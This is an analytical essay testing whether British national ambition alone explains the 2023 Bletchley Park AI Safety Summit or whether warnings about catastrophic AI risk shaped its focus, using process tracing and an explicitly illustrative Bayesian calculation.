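# Did British national interest alone produce the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit?

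## The summit and how to test explanations of it

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house near London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was about the safety of frontier AI, the government's term that year for general-purpose AI models at or beyond the current state of the art. Governments had discussed AI at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere, but they had never held a summit on frontier AI safety. Britain was not the obvious country to call one, since most of the leading AI companies were American.

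Why there was a summit in Britain at all is a separate question from why it was about frontier safety, when a host could have chosen jobs, bias, investment or help for poorer countries. An explanation may answer the first question well and the second poorly.

### What happened at Bletchley Park

Matt Clifford, an investor who planned the summit as a representative of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, expected around 100 guests, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 governments besides Britain's, seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 universities, think tanks and other groups. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United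 States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, attended, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. China sent a delegation, despite some people's objections.

On the first day the governments published the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk agreed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text, which is broader than the summit's name suggests. It opens with the benefits of AI for health, education and the climate, then covers fairness, privacy, transparency and deceptive content, all of which the governments called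 "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only after these topics. The governments wrote that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse, or from failures to keep a system in line with what people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The governments' commitments were modest. They agreed to identify shared risks and build scientific knowledge of them. Each country would make its own risk-based policies, working with the others where appropriate and allowing for differences in national law. The governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that develop the most powerful models. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that the governments did not try to agree on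 enforceable rules.

A smaller group met on the second day. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. China was not in this group. (Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrongly credited all 28 governments with the testing deal.) The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is loosely worded. It says governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, and to share results where they can do so safely. Sunak presented the agreement as a landmark, but Perrigo pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models in June. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, or whether governments would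 get the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only be able to send the models questions.

The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, became its chair, with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that the model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team it had announced in April, into the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The United States announced its own institute the same week. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

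Participants discussed some proposals without adopting them. Several wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers might, in some cases, have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The UK government recorded both as matters for later meetings.

### Two explanations

The national-interest explanation is that the aims of Britain and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, are enough to account for the summit. Its supporters usually cite four aims: Britain wanted a new role as a convener after leaving the European Union, it wanted AI companies to set up and grow in London, Sunak wanted a legacy, and Britain wanted to offer itself as a meeting place for the United States and China.

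Governments generally host summits because they expect to gain something, and British ministers were open about this. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". A week after the summit, the technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). On the eve of the summit, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told technology executives at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk of all was missing out on what AI could offer. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw the summit as the government's attempt to get close to the American AI industry, with the wartime glamour of Bletchley as cover.

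The safety-influence explanation holds that people and companies changed what the government did by warning of catastrophic AI risk. By 2023 they had an audience they had previously lacked. Perrigo attributes this to the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched a year earlier and which revived a once obscure school of thought about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Supporters and critics of outside influence on the summit often describe the same thing. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained at Bletchley of "complete industry capture of this conversation". Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote proudly that its staff had worked with the British behind the scenes and had made the case for the expert panel and for testing models before release. Both accounts imply that the summit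 would have looked different without outsiders.

The two explanations can both be true. A prime minister can want prestige for his country and also be frightened of a technology, and he may not know which moved him more. Hardly anyone denies that Britain stood to gain from the summit, so showing that it did can't refute the safety-influence explanation. The dispute is over whether national interest was sufficient alone. This is a counterfactual question about whether Britain would still have held the summit if the researchers, campaigners and worried company heads had been absent and everything else, including Sunak's ambitions, had stayed the same.

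### What there is to explain

There are at least five facts about the summit to explain: that governments held a summit on AI, that Britain hosted it, that it took place in November 2023, that these particular people were invited, and that its subject was frontier safety. British ambition is a very good reason for Britain to host, but it would have been just as good a reason if the summit had been on a different subject. The success of ChatGPT explains much of why an AI summit took place in 2023 rather than 2019, whichever explanation is right. The guest list mostly follows from the subject. The two explanations are therefore most likely to differ over why the subject was frontier safety.

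A host in 2023 could choose from roughly four subjects. The British government named most of the forums in the last column below when it announced the summit or summed it up.

| Subject | What delegates would discuss | Where governments were already working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | AI help with biological or cyber attacks; loss of human control | In part the G7's Hiroshima process, with its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
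| Ethics and standards | Bias, privacy, human rights, technical standards | Council of Europe treaty talks; UNESCO and OECD recommendations; standards bodies |
| Investment and growth | Skills, data, computing power, use of AI in business and public services | For the most part, each country's own programmes |
| Development and inclusion | Access for poorer countries; AI for the UN's development goals | The UN's AI for Good programme; a planned African Union strategy |

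Supporters of the national-interest explanation can draw an argument from that last column. Several forums already dealt with ethics, so another conference on it would have made Britain one convener among many, while almost none dealt with frontier safety. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made a similar point, saying that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes".

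The argument is decent but has two weaknesses. First, not many international forums covered investment and growth either, and that topic was closer to what Britain wanted for London. Second, a government that outsiders had persuaded to worry about catastrophe would have written much the same sentence, because it too would have needed a polite reason for leaving out other topics.

Judging by the papers it issued before the summit, Britain chose frontier safety quite firmly. Four of the five objectives the UK government announced on 4 September were about frontier AI or research into AI safety, and the fifth was to show how safe AI could do good. In the introduction to the summit, officials narrowed the focus to two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

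The agenda had broadened by November. Kak told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have shifted late to include nearer-term harms, which she welcomed, and Cuéllar describes delegates arguing over how much room to give bias, disinformation and jobs. But the two explanations are about Britain's choice as host, and the early papers are a better guide to what it wanted because they didn't have to satisfy 27 other countries, as the declaration did.

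### How political scientists test rival explanations

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the safety campaigners to see whether the summit would still have happened. Historians and political scientists face the same problem when they try to explain any one-off event, and they usually turn to process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation would have left behind and then looking for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into types in 1997, and Andrew Bennett developed the scheme. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets it out as four tests.

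A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. For the safety-influence explanation, a fair test is whether somebody who feared catastrophic risk reached ministers or officials before they settled the summit's subject. Passing supports the explanation only slightly, since many people reach ministers without changing anything. For the national-interest explanation, the test is whether Sunak and his advisers held the aims in question when they made the decision, rather than attributing them to the decision afterwards.

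Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only modestly. Suppose historians found a note from early 2023 in which an official recorded that the summit was going to be about jobs until a meeting with AI researchers changed the prime minister's mind. That would nearly settle the question in favour of safety influence. A note ranking possible themes by the prestige each would bring to Britain, written before any outsider had suggested frontier safety, would support the national-interest explanation almost as strongly. Both notes are hypothetical, and failing to find them means little because officials don't write everything down and governments are slow to release what they do write.

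The weakest of Collier's tests is the straw in the wind, which slightly favours one explanation. The guest list is evidence of about that strength. It included the Alignment Research Center, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which are all concerned with extreme risks, but one would expect them at a summit on frontier safety no matter who had picked the subject. It also included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which concentrate on harms that AI already does. The strongest test, the doubly decisive one, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Evaluators rarely have evidence that good, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

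The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman think these labels encourage people to treat evidence as a test that an explanation passes or fails, when support is a matter of degree. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), they recommend a more direct procedure. The researcher states the rival explanations and gives each a starting probability. For each piece of evidence, the researcher then imagines a world where the first explanation is true, estimates how probable the evidence would be there, and does the same for the second. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence should move anyone's opinion. Evidence that is equally likely in both worlds has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion.

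The procedure works best with rival explanations that exclude each other, but both motives may have been at work at Bletchley. In a note added in 2019, Collier accepted that rival explanations can overlap. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, prefer to reword them so that they don't. In the old argument over whether greed or grievance drives rebellions, for example, both can matter, so they would compare "greed is the primary motive" with "grievance is the primary motive", which can't both be true. One can add further rivals in which the two motives combine, but each must state how they combine, because they think a claim that something "matters, too" is too vague for anyone to work out what evidence to expect from it.

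The natural explanations of the summit to compare are "national interest alone" and "national interest plus safety influence". In the simplest version of the second, British ambitions made Sunak want to host something and the warnings determined what it was about. In a stronger version, the warnings also prompted the idea of a summit. A third possibility, safety influence with no national interest, is hard to take seriously after Scully's statement to Parliament.

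When the rival explanations are set up this way, national interest is part of both. The plentiful evidence that Britain wanted to lead is therefore about as likely under one as under the other, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Ministers' boasts about global leadership, for example, support a point that both sides already accept.

Fairfield and Charman advise treating a person's account of events as evidence that the person made that statement, then estimating how likely they were to make it if each explanation were true. Sunak told the summit that he had called it because leaders have a duty to address new dangers, however difficult that may be. A prime minister alarmed by Bengio would give that reason, but so would one thinking mainly of Britain's standing. Cuéllar's account of Carnegie's part deserves the same treatment. Think tanks depend partly on their reputation for influence,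 so he would have had reason to stress Carnegie's part even if its effect was small. If three newspapers repeat one briefing from Downing Street, their reports together amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures that follow are invented, to show how the reasoning goes. Start at even odds, so that "national interest alone" and "national interest plus safety influence" each have a probability of 50%. The evidence is that Britain chose a frontier-safety agenda, a programme centred on severe risks from frontier AI. The rule for updating is short:

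new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose national interest alone would have produced this agenda 20% of the time, and national interest plus safety influence 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 that safety influence played a part, which is a probability of 80%.

If national interest alone would instead have led to a frontier-safety agenda 60% of the time, perhaps because few others had taken up the subject, the ratio falls to 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. The probability that safety influence played a part then rises from 50% to only 57%. Under this assumption, the choice of subject is weak evidence, a "straw in the wind", rather than the strong evidence it seemed to be under the earlier one.

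Even odds are only one place to start. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several, to see how much the result depends on them:

| Starting probability that safety influence played a part | If national interest alone gives the agenda a 20% chance | If national interest alone gives it a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |
| 75% | 92% | 80% |

A sceptic who starts at 25% and accepts the lower figure reaches the same estimate as a neutral person who accepts the higher one. People can agree on every fact about the summit and still reach very different estimates, for reasons unrelated to the summit's documents.

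Even the ratio of 4 is too weak to count as a smoking gun, according to Fairfield and Charman, although Bennett used the same ratio in an example of one. They measure evidence in decibels, with ten decibels for every factor of ten in the ratio. A ratio of 4 comes to 6 decibels, which they call "salient, but not decisive". A ratio of 1.33 comes to just over 1 decibel, about the smallest change of opinion that anyone can reliably quantify. For decisive evidence they suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. They also admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary, and that the main benefit may be to show people exactly where they disagree.

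The disagreement here is over the 20% and the 60%. With four subjects to choose from, a host with no preference would pick each a quarter of the time. An estimate of 20% therefore means that Britain's motives gave it no particular reason to prefer frontier safety, while 60% means that they favoured frontier safety more strongly than ethics, growth and development combined. The 80% matters much less. If the rival explanation is given 60%, raising the 80% to 95% increases the probability of safety influence only from 57% to 61%.

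So the dispute is about how strongly the British motives favoured this subject over the other three. One can investigate this by asking which subject each motive, taken separately, would have led a government to choose. One can also look at what Britain proposed at other times, and at what other governments with similar ambitions chose when they hosted.

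## The wish for a convening role after Brexit

Britain left the European Union in January 2020 and gave up its vote on EU law. This mattered in technology policy because companies that want to reach EU consumers tend to follow EU rules, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, British companies selling in the EU could expect to have to comply with it, but British ministers had no part in writing it. Britain was also outside the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials discuss technology rules. Diana Villiers Negroponte, in the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, called this a membership lost through Brexit, but the council was founded in 2021 and Britain never belonged to it.

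Britain's market is too small for its rules to spread as the EU's do, but the country still had convening power, the ability to bring others to a meeting that it hosts and whose agenda it sets. To use that power, a government needs an issue that worries other governments and that no existing body has taken charge of. AI fitted this description very well in early 2023. ChatGPT had made it urgent, and half a dozen bodies were working on parts of it, but none had taken charge of the whole. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), an article published a week before the summit, asked whether there could be a "London effect". Any such effect would at first rest largely on convening power and on setting an example.

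### What ministers wrote before the summit

Two years before the summit, the UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), a review of foreign and defence policy issued under Boris Johnson, promised to "use our convening power" and to establish norms for cyberspace, emerging technology, data and space. Speed and agility were to be the "determining characteristic" of foreign policy after Brexit. The review used the term "regulatory diplomacy" for bringing governments, standards bodies and industry together to influence rules, above all where technology was changing fast.

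Britain was already hosting many international meetings. The UK government listed a NATO leaders' meeting in 2019, and an Africa investment summit and a vaccine summit in 2020. It was due to host the G7 and the UN climate conference in 2021, and planned a conference on religious freedom for 2022. A government that hosts so readily needs little persuading to host again. But the meetings had hardly anything in common apart from the host, so it would be hard to predict from them which subject Britain would choose next.

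Sunak's government updated the review in March 2023. The *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* named the "emerging digital and tech order" as one of the areas where Britain would try to shape international affairs. Its discussion of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, was mostly about Britain having its own, and the new taskforce was to advance "sovereign capability". The fifteen headline conclusions announced two gatherings that Britain would host in 2024, one for European leaders and one on investment in Africa, but none on AI.

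The UK government published the document closest to the eventual summit, *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), on 22 March 2023. In it, ministers set five international priorities for AI, the fifth of which was to start an "inclusive international dialogue" on its current and future risks, with "general AI systems" as the example. They promised a proactive approach to "existential risks" and wanted to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". Elsewhere in the strategy, they wrote of using "the freedoms afforded by Brexit" to set rules for critical technologies quickly.

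This is a problem for both explanations. Ministers published the strategy more than two months before experts warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do, and before Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The idea that Britain should start international talks on AI risk therefore predates the events of that May, which counts against any account in which they gave Sunak the whole idea. But officials thinking only about Britain's place in the world would probably not have written "existential risks" or "human-aligned". Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use those terms, and somebody had brought them into government by March.

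A dialogue is also much less than a summit. The other four priorities included technical standards and a leading role at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN, so a reader in March would have expected Britain to work mainly through bodies like these.

The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 June, combined the two motives. It cited the experts' warning of the week before, called Britain "well-placed to convene" and said that leaving the EU let it act "more quickly and agilely". Sunak was in Washington that week with three proposals, according to the Wilson Center: the summit, a global AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an international research body under CERN, the European physics laboratory. All three would have given Britain a founding role, but a watchdog modelled on the nuclear agency makes sense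 only if one thinks AI is very dangerous. Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* says that when a reporter asked why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized nation", Sunak replied that Britain was a global leader in AI.

The wish to convene passes the hoop test for national interest, since ministers held it well before they announced the summit. Many commentators also read the summit this way. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, said in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU" was just what Britain would want to show it could provide after Brexit. Hardman, in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, thought that for Sunak the summit was partly about the country's identity after Brexit. More sceptically, the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* described the summit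 as a bid for "a seat at the global table" by a country unwilling to align with the EU and unimportant to the Americans. These writers had much the same speeches and documents to work from as everyone else, so their agreement adds only a little to that evidence.

### The forums already at work

When Britain announced the summit in June, some critics made the fair objection, recalled by Chatham House, that it added one more process to a crowded field.

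| Forum | What it dealt with in 2023 | Legal force | Britain's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI, sorted by risk; lawmakers were also negotiating duties for makers of general-purpose models | Binding once passed | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | One of seven members, with Japan in the chair |
| OECD | General principles for trustworthy AI | Voluntary | Member |
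| Global Partnership on AI | Projects to turn principles into practice | Voluntary | Founding member |
| Council of Europe | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it | Member, taking part in the talks |
| United Nations | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics; a new advisory body | Voluntary | Member, with a permanent Security Council seat |

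Several of these bodies overlapped. The OECD, for example, housed the Global Partnership's secretariat and later took on monitoring companies under the G7's code, according to Rachovitsa in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation in 2021. The G7 released its principles and code only on 30 October, two days before the summit, and the UN's advisory body was also new that autumn, as Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) noted.

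Britain had a place in every forum in the table except the EU, but it led none of them. It came closest in July, when it used its Security Council seat to convene the council's first briefing on AI.

### Why a latecomer might choose frontier safety

If ministers had cared only about making Britain the country that brought others together, they would have had good reasons to avoid ethics as a topic. A London conference on fairness and transparency could hardly have improved on texts that nearly every government had already accepted, and people would have compared it with the EU's legally binding rules.

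Britain had recently hosted a meeting on a broad subject, the 2021 Future Tech Forum, where governments and companies discussed how to use data and new technology responsibly. By March 2023 the UK government was describing the OECD's Global Forum on Technology as the way to secure the Future Tech Forum's legacy. A body with permanent staff and dozens of members can take over a general discussion of technology more easily than a discussion of a subject it has barely touched.

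Frontier safety also suited a host that had convening power but little else to offer. Only a few countries and companies could build the most advanced models, as Chatham House pointed out, so a meeting of about 100 people could include most of those whose decisions mattered. No meeting that size could do the same for AI and employment, where decisions rest with millions of firms. Nor did Britain need its own AI law to host talks on frontier safety. Sunak was saying that countries shouldn't rush to regulate, and his AI minister told Bloomberg that no AI bill was planned for the coming session of Parliament (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023). If the summit had been about regulation, Sunak would have been asking other countries to follow one that had chosen not to regulate.

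There was also a diplomatic advantage, because officials could assure the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 that Britain wasn't trying to take over their work. Officials consulted all three before the summit, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*.

This is a strong argument. On this account, frontier safety was a sensible choice even for an ambitious government with no particular fear of AI. The argument has two difficulties. The lesser is that the field was only roughly "unoccupied", and became less so every month. The G7 had begun its Hiroshima process in May, EU lawmakers were negotiating over general-purpose models, and over the summer the White House obtained safety commitments from leading American companies. In June Britain could still expect to hold the first summit, but others had already taken up the subject. If anything, this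 competition helps to explain why Britain hurried.

The greater difficulty is that other subjects were also open to Britain. None of the six forums dealt mainly with jobs, which concern voters in every country. (Britain did not invite the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, and the unions complained.) Investment and growth were open too, but a country that wanted to convene others had reason to prefer safety to these. Governments compete for investment and have little reason to come to London to agree about it, whereas a dangerous model built in one country may harm people in another.

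AI security is a more serious rival. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day at Bletchley, described three camps of delegates in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some feared for the survival of the species, and some thought the dangers slight. Martin placed himself in a middle group that saw a series of manageable problems, including cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons, and wanted designers to make systems secure from the start. A summit on that programme would have drawn on the National Cyber Security Centre, of which Britain was proud, and would have suited nearly all the same guests. Britain chose a similar programme but added a second theme, loss of control over advanced systems. The convening motive explains the first theme, misuse, fairly well, but it doesn't explain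 why Britain added loss of control, which many delegates thought far-fetched and which made the summit easier to mock.

### Who made the subject available

A subject on which no government has held a summit is useful to a host only if it has a name that other governments recognise, people to invite, and something for them to agree on at the end. By the summer of 2023 frontier AI safety had all three, and the British government had not supplied them on its own. It acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on definitions that civil society groups and companies already used. The June announcement drew much of its urgency from the experts' warning and included endorsements of the summit from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

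Those who explain the summit by national interest can fairly reply that somebody always works on a subject before a government takes it up, and that having an idea ready is different from persuading a government to use it. Climate scientists did the work that made the Glasgow climate conference possible, but this does not show that Johnson hosted it without regard for Britain's standing.

The reply is right about persuasion, but it doesn't show that national interest was enough. Without the researchers, campaigners and worried company heads, frontier safety would have had no accepted name and no obvious guest list. Officials might still have identified misuse as a risk by themselves, since security agencies routinely think about weapons and cyberattacks. It is much harder to see how they would have identified loss of control. The argument that the subject was unoccupied explains why Britain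 would take up frontier safety once others had developed it. To defend the claim that national interest was enough, a supporter has to treat that earlier work as background and ask only whether anyone still needed to push in 2023.

### How far other countries accepted Britain as convener

The summit went well as a gathering. Britain put representatives of the United States, China and the EU on one stage, and Bloomberg called it a diplomatic coup. Gill judged that the results were near the best that could plausibly have been expected two weeks earlier, since important guests had confirmed very late. But Joe Biden stayed away, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader to attend besides Britain's prime minister. Gill also thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead, and that British influence might already have peaked.

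The United States showed the limits of Britain's convening role in the same week. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave tasks to six departments. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* explains that the order's most forceful part used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry, to make companies working on advanced models notify the government and share their safety tests. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no comparable obligation. On 1 November, six days after Sunak had announced the "world's first" AI safety institute, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the summit that her country would set up its own. She added that "we will compete as nations". Kamala Harris gave a speech on American policy away from the conference to get more press attention.

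Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. Bloomberg's reporters saw Britain as a junior partner that had needed Biden's backing in June before it could host. Their investment figures support that view, since British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a third of the Chinese total and under a tenth of the American. Hardman noted that Sunak had earlier proposed a single institute and now had to welcome two.

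Martin interpreted the same events the opposite way. In a more optimistic country, he wrote, people would have seen a smaller power's initiative acting as a "forcing function" on a superpower, because bureaucracies need deadlines and Britain had given Washington one. The dates partly support him, since the order and the institute are unlikely to have arrived in the week of the summit by chance. But an order of that length takes months to prepare, and it built on promises the companies had made over the summer, so the summit date probably affected when Biden signed it more than what was in it. A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plan for the institute months before and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Officials tend to give such accounts when reporters ask whether an ally has upstaged them, but if this one is true, the Americans had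 their plan before Sunak announced his and were not simply copying it.

None of this is direct evidence of why Britain held the summit, since a government may want a role and fail to get it. It does show that frontier safety had a disadvantage for a government that wanted only to convene, because most of the companies were American and Washington could take over the subject whenever it liked. A more modest topic would have been easier to keep but would have drawn less important guests, so a host seeking prestige might well have accepted the risk.

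### What this motive leads one to expect

| Fact to explain | What the wish to convene predicts | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A summit on AI | A meeting on some fast-rising issue without a settled forum; after ChatGPT, AI was the leading candidate | Moderate |
| Britain as host | Britain hosts, and says that it leads | Strong |
| November 2023 | A date before the EU and the G7 finish their own work; the wish itself dates from at least 2021 | Weak to moderate |
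| These guests | The United States, China, the EU and the leading companies, with as many heads of government as possible | Moderate |
| Frontier safety | A subject on which no other forum leads and countries need one another; misuse fits better than loss of control | Weak to moderate |

The last row again starts with a 25% chance for each of the four subjects. The convening motive makes ethics much less likely and development, where the UN had a head start, somewhat less likely. It also gives a reason to prefer safety to growth. A reasonable guess is that it raises the chance of frontier safety to about 40%, provided that others had already developed the subject. If Britain's other motives favoured no subject, and the rival explanation still gives frontier safety the 80% chance used earlier, the likelihood ratio would be 2. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance that safety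 influence played a part at 67%. The 40% guess would have to be much lower for a summit that included loss of control, or if nobody had developed frontier safety as a subject by 2023.

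## The wish to make London a centre for AI companies

Sunak wanted Britain to convene other governments on AI and also to build up its own AI industry. The second aim required companies to hire people in London and keep them there, which a well-attended summit would not necessarily achieve. He had made economic growth one of his five priorities as prime minister, at a time of weak productivity and stagnant business investment, and AI was one of the few industries in which Britain could plausibly claim to be close to the leading countries.

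### What Britain had in 2023

Britain's greatest asset was Google DeepMind. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, DeepMind began in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it became the most influential British AI company. In 2023 Google brought its AI research together under DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Britain also had strong universities, including four of the world's top ten by Sunak's count.

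The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2022* (2023) found 3,170 AI companies, with about 50,000 people in AI jobs and £10.6 billion in AI revenue. The companies' output, minus what they bought from other businesses, added £3.7 billion to the economy. Three quarters of their registered offices were in London and the two regions next to it.

Ministers often mentioned that Britain ranked third in the world in AI. The figures below for private investment in AI companies come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute.

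| Country | Private AI investment, 2022 | Newly funded AI companies, 2022 | Private AI investment, 2013–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $47.4 billion | 542 | $248.9 billion |
| China | $13.4 billion | 160 | $95.1 billion |
| Britain | $4.4 billion | 99 | $18.2 billion |
| Israel | $3.2 billion | 73 | $10.8 billion |
| India | $3.2 billion | 57 | $7.7 billion |

Britain ranked third in private AI investment, far behind second place and not far ahead of fourth. Sunak told investors that more money went into technology in Britain than in France and Germany combined. For private AI investment in 2022 this was true, but only by $4.4 billion to $4.1 billion. American investment was 11 times Britain's in 2022 and 17.8 times in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024). Ministers planning the summit could not have known the 2023 figure, but the 2022 gap was reason enough to look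 for an advantage other than money.

The totals also combine two rather different industries. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024) groups 25 companies separately, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These 25 accounted for 38% of the revenue and 20% of the employees. Nearly all the other 3,700 or so companies were small or medium-sized, and most sold AI products or services without building frontier models. Frontier safety directly concerned some of the 25 and hardly any of the others.

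### The March 2023 white paper

The government published its plan for regulating AI on 29 March 2023, the same day as the first set of industry figures. The white paper, a formal statement of intended policy, was aptly titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. They proposed no AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

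*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* called specific action on foundation models "premature", because it might stifle innovation, slow adoption and distort a thriving industry. In her foreword Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote that having left the EU, Britain was free to make itself an "AI superpower", and that its approach would be a "strong incentive" for foreign AI businesses to set up there. She stated the London motive plainly more than two months before the government announced the summit, so this motive passes the hoop test too.

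The white paper does mention extreme risks, listing "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, in a box on risk assessment. It places them among the unlikely but grave dangers that a central team should monitor. It also suggests tracking how much computing power developers use to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report the largest. So the officials working on growth knew about the subject that later dominated the summit, but gave it only a few lines in a very long document. Ritchie and colleagues also conclude that the government put growth ahead of emerging risks.

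Comparing March with June is about as close as one can get to isolating the growth motive. Sunak was prime minister in March, when loss of control was a minor item, and in June, when he announced a summit on AI safety. The economy had hardly changed in between. A motive that stayed the same can't by itself explain why the policy changed, so something else must have contributed. That could have been the warnings from researchers and company heads, the growing public interest in ChatGPT, or the start of the G7's work on AI in May.

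The comparison is imperfect because officials take months to write a white paper, so this one partly reflects what they thought in 2022, when the government told regulators in an earlier policy paper to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The white paper also dealt mainly with regulation inside Britain. The international technology strategy, published a week earlier, gave existential risk a more prominent place. Existential risk seems to have entered foreign policy before it had much effect on industrial policy, which counts slightly against the view that ministers took it up to attract companies.

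### The summit that growth alone suggests

A summit based on the white paper would probably have started with what AI companies lacked. The first industry study had already noted that money for young companies might be getting scarcer. The second study, by largely the same team, surveyed 297 companies. Of these, 70% said they needed more computing power and 53% said that difficulty in raising equity was holding back their growth.

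A summit on those problems would have covered investment, adoption and skills. Its guests would have included pension funds, chipmakers, universities and large employers that had yet to use AI. Ministers would have announced funding, and perhaps visas for engineers or a new data centre.

Foreign governments were rivals for the same companies, so they might have come only to discuss compatible rules. In its white paper, the British government wanted such rules so that British companies could sell abroad without meeting different requirements in each country. But that would have been a meeting of trade officials, with no obvious reason to invite the American vice-president. Britain already had an annual industry event, London Tech Week, for its pitch to companies and investors.

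### How safety could bring in business

Sunak (2023) linked attracting business to AI safety in *PM London Tech Week speech*, which he gave to the tech industry on 12 June, five days after his government announced the summit. He spent much of the speech promoting Britain's tax regime, its visas and his planned reforms to stock market and pension rules. He then said that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and concluded that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

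His plan had three parts. Britain would do safety research at home, with £100 million for the taskforce announced in April. It would host the summit, and he said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. It would also use AI in schools, hospitals and other public services. He told the audience that all this was part of making Britain the best country in the world for tech.

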